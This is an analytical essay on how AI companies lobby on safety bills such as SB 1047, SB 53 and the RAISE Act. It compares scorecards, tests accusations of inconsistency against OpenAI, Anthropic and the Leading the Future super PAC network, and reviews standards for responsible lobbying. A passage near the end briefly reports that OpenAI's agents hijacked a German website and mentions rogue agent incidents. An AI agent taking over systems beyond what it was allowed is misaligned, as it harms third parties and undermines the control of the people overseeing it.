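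Two of the study's rules would cause problems if applied to lobbying. First, the scorers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Under the same rule, a company could get full credit for endorsing one safety bill while its lobbyists fought the next. Second, the scorers used only information that the companies had released themselves, not press reports or leaks. This rule would exclude most evidence of indirect lobbying.

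Another option is to describe policy positions without grading them. When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received and published 10,068 replies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of these closely and used a language model to sort the full set by worldview. The model chose two labels for each reply from a list of six:

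- accelerationist
- responsible AI advocate
- open AI innovator
- safety advocate
- public interest AI
- national security hawk

They found that frontier developers and internet platforms tended to be accelerationists, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as responsible AI advocates. The industry's replies contained little advocacy for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

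Labelling a reply accelerationist doesn't require deciding whether accelerationists are right, but sorting replies still requires choices about what counts as each worldview. Carvão and colleagues told the model to classify a reply as that of a national security hawk if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked for comments under an order to remove barriers to American leadership, so any company trying to please it had a reason to write that way. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the worldviews, but both were following the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the categories were good.

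The labels are also too broad for judging a company's position on a bill. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence cites replies from OpenAI, Google and Meta to the same consultation as examples of support for federal preemption. Calling these companies accelerationists may help explain why they wanted preemption, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a strict federal law in exchange.

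Counts of lobbyists and spending don't measure which policies companies lobby for. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, so a ranking by spending would make Anthropic the more aggressive lobbyist. But the Institute's reviewers considered Anthropic's policy engagement generally positive and OpenAI's more hostile. Public Citizen's count of federal AI lobbyists has the same limitation because it includes every side.

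Lobbying totals also leave out election money, which can be much larger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails. That is about ten times what Anthropic spent on lobbying for the quarter. Leading the Future, a committee co-founded by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such committee. A scorer who adds up these contributions still needs a benchmark to decide which ones helped.

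### AI Lab Watch's record

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, comes closer to what a lobbying scorecard would need. It records what companies and their trade groups have said about particular measures, including SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, federal preemption and the EU AI Act, but does not grade these statements. The Institute dates the site's latest update to September 2025, so the record does not cover the Illinois law or OpenAI's change of course in 2026.

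Stein-Perlman is unusually frank about his benchmark. In 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act seemed to him too weak to make much difference. But experts he trusts were more optimistic, so he concluded that both bills would do substantial good, though he admitted he didn't really understand why.

Relying on people who know more is reasonable, and InfluenceMap relies on the IPCC in much the same way. But anyone can read the IPCC's reasons and see how confident it is in each finding. A company that Stein-Perlman criticised for opposing SB 53 would have no way to answer the experts who persuaded him.

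He also distinguishes weak from strong regulation, which the Institute's scale does not. He thinks every American frontier company opposes strong regulation to some degree, and that Anthropic basically opposes anything beyond transparency. If so, the difference between Anthropic and its rivals is real but fairly small. The gap between a B+ and a B- could give a similar impression, but only by coincidence, because the grades cover so much else.

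### The same positions, coded twice

The Institute and AI Lab Watch overlap on several bills, so it is possible to compare how they record the same company's position.

| Company and bill | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SB 53 | No public stance | Opposes | Standard |
| Meta on SB 53 | No public stance | Qualified approval after the legislature passed it | Evidence |
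| Anthropic on the final SB 1047 | Cautious support | Neutral | Standard |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | No position listed | Criticism from its policy chief | Evidence |

The disagreement about OpenAI concerns a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom that both sources cite. In it, OpenAI urged California to "harmonize" its rules with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements, and warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. The Institute lists the letter as evidence on preemption, and the passages it quotes do not mention SB 53. AI Lab Watch treats the letter as opposition to the bill.

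AI Lab Watch's reading is better. SB 53 set additional state requirements, so a governor who followed OpenAI's advice would have had little reason to sign it. The Institute's reviewers seem to have agreed, because their comments criticise OpenAI for "opposing SB 53" even though the evidence sheet records no stance. The two scorecards had the same evidence but different standards for what counts as a position on a bill.

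Such a choice can greatly change a score. On LobbyMap's scale, OpenAI might get -2 for opposing SB 1047 and +2 for endorsing Illinois' SB 315, for an average of 50 out of 100. If the analyst also counted the letter as -2 on SB 53, the score would fall to 33.

After the legislature had passed SB 53, Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, with areas for improvement. This is a public stance by any ordinary definition, but the Institute's evidence doesn't include it. How much credit Meta deserves is less clear, because a company risks very little by praising a bill after the legislature has finished with the text, though the governor still had to decide whether to sign it.

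Both sources again rely on one letter to judge Anthropic's position on SB 1047. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which the Future of Life Institute describes as cautious support. Anthropic added that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. Stein-Perlman codes the company as neutral and thinks many readers have overstated the letter's support for the bill. Someone who considers a bill only slightly better than nothing might prefer a veto and a better bill the following year.

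"Neutral" seems to describe the letter better, because Anthropic did not ask the governor to sign the bill. But "cautious support" isn't unreasonable, since Anthropic told the governor that the bill was likely to do more good than harm while Google, Meta and OpenAI were lobbying against it. More evidence from the letter would not settle which label is right, because the two sources use different standards for how much a company has to say before it counts as a supporter.

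The Institute's entry for Anthropic has no evidence on the RAISE Act, although Jack Clark, who was leading the company's policy work, criticised the bill in 2025. A principle that individuals don't speak for companies can't explain the omission, because the Institute counts a post by Musk as evidence for xAI.

Compared with AI Lab Watch, the Institute's evidence reflects better on Anthropic in two cases and on OpenAI in one, and worse on Meta in one. Four cases are too few to show a bias towards any company.

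Indirect lobbying causes a similar problem within the Future of Life Institute's evidence. CCIA, which represents both Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. In Meta's entry, the Institute writes that Meta opposed the Act "through" CCIA and other groups, but in Google's entry it writes that industry groups "with ties to Google" opposed it. A reviewer could easily hold the veto request against Meta more than against Google, although both companies were members of CCIA. AI Lab Watch names the companies that each trade group represents and leaves readers to decide how much of the group's opposition to attribute to each member.

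## How does a disputed benchmark weaken accusations of inconsistency, and which survive?

A company can accept the whole record of its lobbying and still deny, perhaps honestly, that its beliefs about risk required it to lobby differently. To sustain a charge of inconsistency, a critic then has to find something the company did that its own explanation doesn't account for. The results of that search have been quite different for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, Anthropic's support of disclosure laws and Leading the Future's election spending.

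### OpenAI and the federal argument

Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license AI developers in May 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that stopped well short of licensing. Two former OpenAI researchers criticised this opposition in a letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

OpenAI's reply, in its letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was that it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them (OpenAI, 2024). Its best argument was that the bill dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which federal agencies already employ specialists to handle, and that California would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. Someone who takes catastrophic risk very seriously could accept this argument. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat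 on the House committee responsible for AI, also wrote a letter opposing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's answer that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the proposed oversight board, but it objected to a state being in charge of them. By that reasoning, the objection would not apply if Congress enacted the same provisions, so it is fair to check whether OpenAI asked Congress for anything similar.

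In the letter, OpenAI referred to "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three federal bills it supported. One would have given the new US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third concerned AI education. None would have placed safety duties on frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not, as Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* explains.

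In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a federal law that came closer to what Altman had suggested. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced models. OpenAI didn't mention the outline in its letter, perhaps because it was not yet a bill, but OpenAI could still have cited it as the kind of law it wanted.

Less than seven months later, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's request for a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" and for relief from "overly burdensome state laws". More than 781 AI bills were then pending in state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Depending on its wording, federal preemption could have removed state rules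 on deepfakes and biased hiring, which OpenAI's 2024 letter had said were suitable for states to regulate.

None of this proves that OpenAI was insincere in 2024. By March 2025, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and a request for licensing would have failed. That explains why OpenAI didn't get a binding federal law, but not why it wanted state laws preempted before there was one. The broad accusation, that anyone worried about catastrophe had to support SB 1047, fails because there is no agreed benchmark. The narrower accusation that survives is that OpenAI opposed a state law on the ground that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and then asked the federal government for a voluntary scheme.

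OpenAI's requests changed again in 2026. It now calls for mandatory federal rules, which fits the 2024 argument much better than its 2025 requests did. It has also backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The 2025 inconsistency remains, but the change is a reason not to treat every appeal to the federal government as a delaying tactic.

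### Anthropic, accused from both sides

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026). Some safety campaigners have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic supports disclosure laws and little else.

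Regulatory capture usually means an industry has gained control of its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Sacks seems to have meant that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year.

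| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05 percent |
| $500 million | 1 percent |
| $20 million | 25 percent |

The largest developer might gain from such a law, because the cost would hardly affect it and could ruin the smallest.

A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei replied in a public statement that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that start-ups were important customers and that Anthropic would prefer a uniform federal standard. He slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller company still has some duties if it trains a model above the law's computing threshold, but few start-ups could afford training on that scale. The developer with $20 million in the example would therefore normally pay nothing, and the capture theory would apply mainly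 to rivals that were already large.

The same endorsement of SB 53 can earn opposite verdicts, depending on what the judge believes about the danger and the law.

| What the judge believes | What SB 53 looks like | Verdict on Anthropic's endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is unlikely, and state rules hold back American companies | A cost with little benefit | Bad: Anthropic is using fear to burden its rivals |
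| Catastrophe is likely, and disclosure won't prevent it | A weak substitute for real limits | Poor: Anthropic is settling for what suits it |
| The danger is uncertain, and disclosure would produce evidence | A useful first step | Good |

No fact about Anthropic's conduct would move a judge from one row to another. The two hostile verdicts also weaken each other, because a law light enough to disappoint campaigners is usually a poor barrier to competitors. Both could still be right, since a law can be too weak to prevent a disaster and still waste competitors' money. Criticism from both sides is not evidence that Anthropic got the balance right.

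Anthropic's spending is just as ambiguous. KERA News (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which, in Anthropic's words, "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". By October, the total was at least $40 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Such sums make it harder to dismiss Anthropic's support for regulation as mere talk, but to Sacks they could equally look like an investment in rules that favour Anthropic.

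The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for business. A single company can have both kinds of motive. Evidence that Anthropic profits from a rule would not show that the rule is bad or that Anthropic's warnings are false. Sacks would have a stronger case if Anthropic had lobbied to extend SB 53 to small start-ups, or had described its warnings in internal documents as a way to hold back competitors, but he offered no evidence of either in his post.

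### Leading the Future and the company that doesn't fund it

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 and wants federal preemption of state AI laws. Its co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million, according to federal filings cited in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

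Critics accuse OpenAI of asking for regulation in its own name while opposing it through the super PAC Leading the Future. In September 2026, Brockman signed the White House's voluntary safety accord on OpenAI's behalf. Meanwhile, Leading the Future was spending to elect candidates such as Julia Letlow of Louisiana, who opposes "heavy-handed" AI regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a campaign against its supporters.

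OpenAI had already replied in June. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations".

Staff members' donations are a poor guide to a company's position. Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, Fearn reports. If every employee's gift counted as the company's, OpenAI would be funding both sides. As president, Brockman has more authority than those seven employees, and the Brockmans gave over 100 times as much. But he did distance himself somewhat from the committee. He told staff in June that he felt terrible about how it reflected on OpenAI, and the couple dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman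 backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Evidence of involvement beyond Brockman's money is more awkward for OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, advised on creating the network. People in AI policy circles also think he picked one of its two leaders, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. He later said the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI deny that the company ever gave money, and OpenAI says Lehane is no longer involved.

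Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, so the claim that OpenAI funds Leading the Future remains unproven despite his messages. But OpenAI wrote its June post to explain how separate it was from the committee, and left out that its own policy chief had helped set the committee up. Readers needed that fact, and they can fault OpenAI for omitting it whatever they think of preemption.

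The committee's positions are also hard to reconcile. It spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Around the same time, it endorsed the act. A committee can support a law and oppose its author for other reasons, but its advertisements don't always show those reasons. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The network spent about $372,000 to air it.

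Bores lost, although Public First, the network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million to help him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race failed. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

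How bad the results were depends on whether one counts candidates or money. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that dozens of the network's candidates won, but that it had saved most of its contributions for people who were likely to win anyway. *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $112 million on the general election, and that two-thirds of it, $74.7 million, went to the losing side. Those figures combine the two industries.

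Neither count is much evidence about AI policy. Democrats did well across the country, and most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". But voters were choosing between candidates with positions on many issues, from data centres to schools, so a defeat for Leading the Future's candidates does not show that its view of federal preemption was wrong.

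### Four replies, and how to test them

Companies accused of inconsistency tend to reply that the bill was badly designed, that the wrong government was acting, that experts disagree, or that regulation would entrench the largest companies. Without an agreed benchmark, critics can't reject any of these replies in advance, but critics can still check whether the company behaves as if it believes what it says.

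A company that supports a bill's goal but objects to its text should be able to name the faulty clause and suggest wording that keeps the goal. The best evidence of whether its objection was sincere is how it responds after legislators change the clause. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 in July 2024. Legislators made several of them in August, and Anthropic then sent the governor a cautiously favourable letter. If its objections had been a pretext, it would have raised new ones.

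But one of those amendments removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had occurred. Someone who considered that power the main point of the bill might conclude that Anthropic's objections were sincere but helped to ruin it. Checking a company's behaviour can reveal that an objection was insincere, but it can't establish that a sincere objection was right.

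A company's objection that the wrong government is regulating is sound when a problem crosses borders or needs expertise that the smaller government lacks. But the company should then be asking the larger government for something comparable. A company that wants regulation and prefers it to be federal would also support state rules until federal ones exist. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. A company that tells California to wait for Congress, and Congress to wait for a global agreement, probably wants to delay regulation at every level.

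Expert disagreement is a good reason for caution only if it concerns the question being decided. Researchers were divided over SB 1047. But a dispute about whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 or 10 percent is no reason to reject a duty to report incidents, which could be worth having at either figure. Citing expert disagreement looks like a pretext if a company quotes sceptics to legislators while treating the same danger as real in its own safety documents, or if it pays for the sceptics' work without disclosing that.

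The objection that a rule would entrench large companies is most plausible when the rule has high fixed costs and no exemption for small developers. An exemption or a subsidy would usually solve the problem, so a company that raises the objection and then fights the exemption shows that entrenchment isn't its real concern. The objection is also odd coming from a market leader, which would be complaining that a rule would help it. It comes more naturally from start-ups and their investors. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House now say that OpenAI wants rules to protect its dominance. But OpenAI has asked to limit the rules to a few leading developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small ones.

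Each reply could be right about one bill. It is tempting to think that a long series of them must be dishonest, and a rough calculation seems to support this. Suppose that a company sincerely wants regulation but finds half of all safety bills badly designed. The chance that it would oppose six in a row is:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent

This assumes that the six judgements are independent. State legislators copy from one another, and if all six bills shared a clause the company disliked, it would oppose all of them. The chance would then be one half. That figure is also a guess about what share of safety bills are good, which cannot be settled without an agreed benchmark. A critic relying on a pattern should therefore choose bills with different designs, and check whether the company ever supported one that went against its own interests.

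### Manufactured doubt and real doubt

Critics often compare AI lobbying with the tobacco industry's campaign to hide the dangers of smoking. The title of David Michaels's *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) comes from a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive called doubt the company's product. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows the same methods, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In these disputes, companies paid to make fairly settled questions look open.

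The most convincing studies of manufactured doubt compare what a company knew with what it told the public. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes found that 80 percent of the company's internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 percent of its newspaper advertorials did so, and 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes could make this accusation from the two sets of documents alone, without deciding which climate policy ExxonMobil should have supported.

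The leading AI developers don't fit this pattern well. Several of their executives have warned the public about catastrophe more loudly than most politicians have. Their lobbyists mostly dispute whether a particular law would help, and that question has no settled answer for a company to hide. Disagreement about the risk itself is also at least partly sincere. Forecasters with no product to sell still disagreed after months of argument, and many academics who reject the extinction scenario would do so without encouragement from industry.

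But sincere doubt can also be useful to a lobbyist. Tobacco companies funded scientists who did real research into other causes of disease. Publicity for this work was enough to make the case against smoking look weaker, so the companies didn't need the scientists to lie. A sceptic's sincerity therefore doesn't clear the sponsor. A critic should find out who paid to spread the sceptic's view and whether the audience knew.

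Some of Leading the Future's associates do badly on this point. In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. Transformer reports that Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign, linked to the network, that paid influencers to spread messages about China. Even accurate posts would have misled readers about how many independent people held these views.

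The closest AI equivalent to ExxonMobil's files would be internal test results that contradicted a company's testimony. According to The Standard, OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website but didn't disclose it. If OpenAI had told legislators during those weeks that agents were very unlikely to escape control, the comparison with ExxonMobil would be fair. OpenAI was instead moving towards support for mandatory rules, though legislators considering such rules still lacked the evidence OpenAI had about its agents.

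### Accusations that need no agreed policy

Supran and Oreskes's method can be extended to lobbying on particular bills, because people can judge whether a description of a bill is accurate without agreeing on whether the bill should pass. In June 2024, the start-up investor Y Combinator warned in a letter about SB 1047 that developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. The bill then required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest but mistaken forecast would not have qualified. Even an opponent of SB 1047 could agree that Y Combinator had misdescribed it.

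OpenAI's letter contains a milder example. It cited three bills as examples of regulating frontier models, but none of them would have done so. Critics making this kind of accusation need to quote the claim next to the clause it describes. They also need to use the draft that was current when the claim was made, because legislators amend bills, as they did when they later removed the perjury clause from SB 1047.

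Saying one thing in public and another in private is a second fault that people can recognise without agreeing on policy. In June 2023, while Altman was travelling the world to call for AI regulation, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He had obtained a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

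The contrast between OpenAI's paper and what Altman said on his tour is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI wrote the paper months before the tour, and a person can want strict rules for future systems while thinking that GPT-3 was fairly harmless. A company contradicts itself when it sends opposite messages about the same rule at about the same time. Critics rarely get evidence of this because they depend on leaks and requests for official documents.

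A company can also send conflicting messages by paying someone else to deliver one of them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future, which endorsed the RAISE Act. According to Transformer, the firm also backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the Act. Regardless of whether the Act is good policy, the firm funded groups on both sides of it. The firm declined to comment.

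A company that is one of many members of a trade association has a better excuse. It may not have known about the association's letter, or it may have argued against it and lost. But if it has publicly endorsed a bill, it can easily and publicly disown the association's opposition to that bill. If it stays silent after learning of the letter, legislators can reasonably assume that it doesn't mind the opposition.

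The timing of an endorsement matters for the same reason. Build American AI endorsed Illinois' SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it. The Standard reports that OpenAI announced its support for four California bills in September, on the same day Governor Newsom signed two of them. Like Meta's late praise for SB 53, these endorsements did little or nothing to help the bills pass, though they aren't false.

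The last of these accusations is that a company opposes bills without ever naming an alternative. It works only against companies that have called for regulation, because a company that wants no new law has already named its alternative, which is to do nothing. For the others, an alternative has to be specific enough that a legislator could draft it and the company would be embarrassed to object later. A demand for independent audits of the largest developers meets that standard, while a call for "a smart federal framework" does not.

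### Standards for how companies lobby

Several organisations have written down what honest lobbying involves. The OECD adopted a recommendation on lobbying in 2010 and revised it in 2024. It is not binding and is addressed mainly to governments, which it asks to disclose who is trying to influence a decision and on whose behalf. The revised text also covers indirect influence, such as through think tanks and social media campaigns. Under rules of this kind, Build American AI could have run the same campaign on X, but readers would have known who was behind it.

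The Responsible Lobbying Framework, published in 2020, is written for organisations that lobby and has five principles: legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity. Transparency includes being truthful as well as open, and consistency means that an organisation's lobbying matches its stated values and its other conduct. These principles cover most of the faults above. Legitimacy is different because it requires that lobbying not go against the public interest. Sacks and a safety campaigner could both apply that principle to Anthropic and still disagree as much as before.

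The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, from 2022, goes into the most detail, with 14 indicators. Under it, companies commit to lobbying in line with the 1.5°C goal, make a board member responsible for this, publish a yearly review of their own lobbying and that of their trade associations, and act when an association's lobbying conflicts with the goal. An AI company could adopt nearly all of these procedures now, but it would need a substitute for the 1.5°C goal. For now, the obvious one is its own published policy position. Readers of the review could then tell whether the company's associations contradict that position, but not whether the position is any good.

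OpenAI has already accepted part of such a standard. In its June post, OpenAI wrote that groups campaigning on AI should be clear about their views, be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement). Build American AI or its vendor clearly failed that standard with the anonymous accounts on X. Critics can fairly judge OpenAI by the same post, in which the company promised to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

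Both sides of the argument have disclosure problems. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First Action, which wants stricter AI laws, doesn't publish a list of its donors either, although Anthropic announced its own gift. Someone who applies a conduct standard evenly has to criticise both groups, including the one whose policies they prefer.

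Judging lobbyists by their conduct can also mean rating the more dangerous one higher. Suppose one developer openly campaigns to abolish incident reporting, publishes every letter it sends to a legislator, lists all its donations and leaves any association that contradicts it. Its rival secretly pays for a campaign that wins a law requiring effective audits. Only the first developer meets the conduct standard, but if catastrophic risk is real, it has made a disaster more likely while its rival has reduced the risk.
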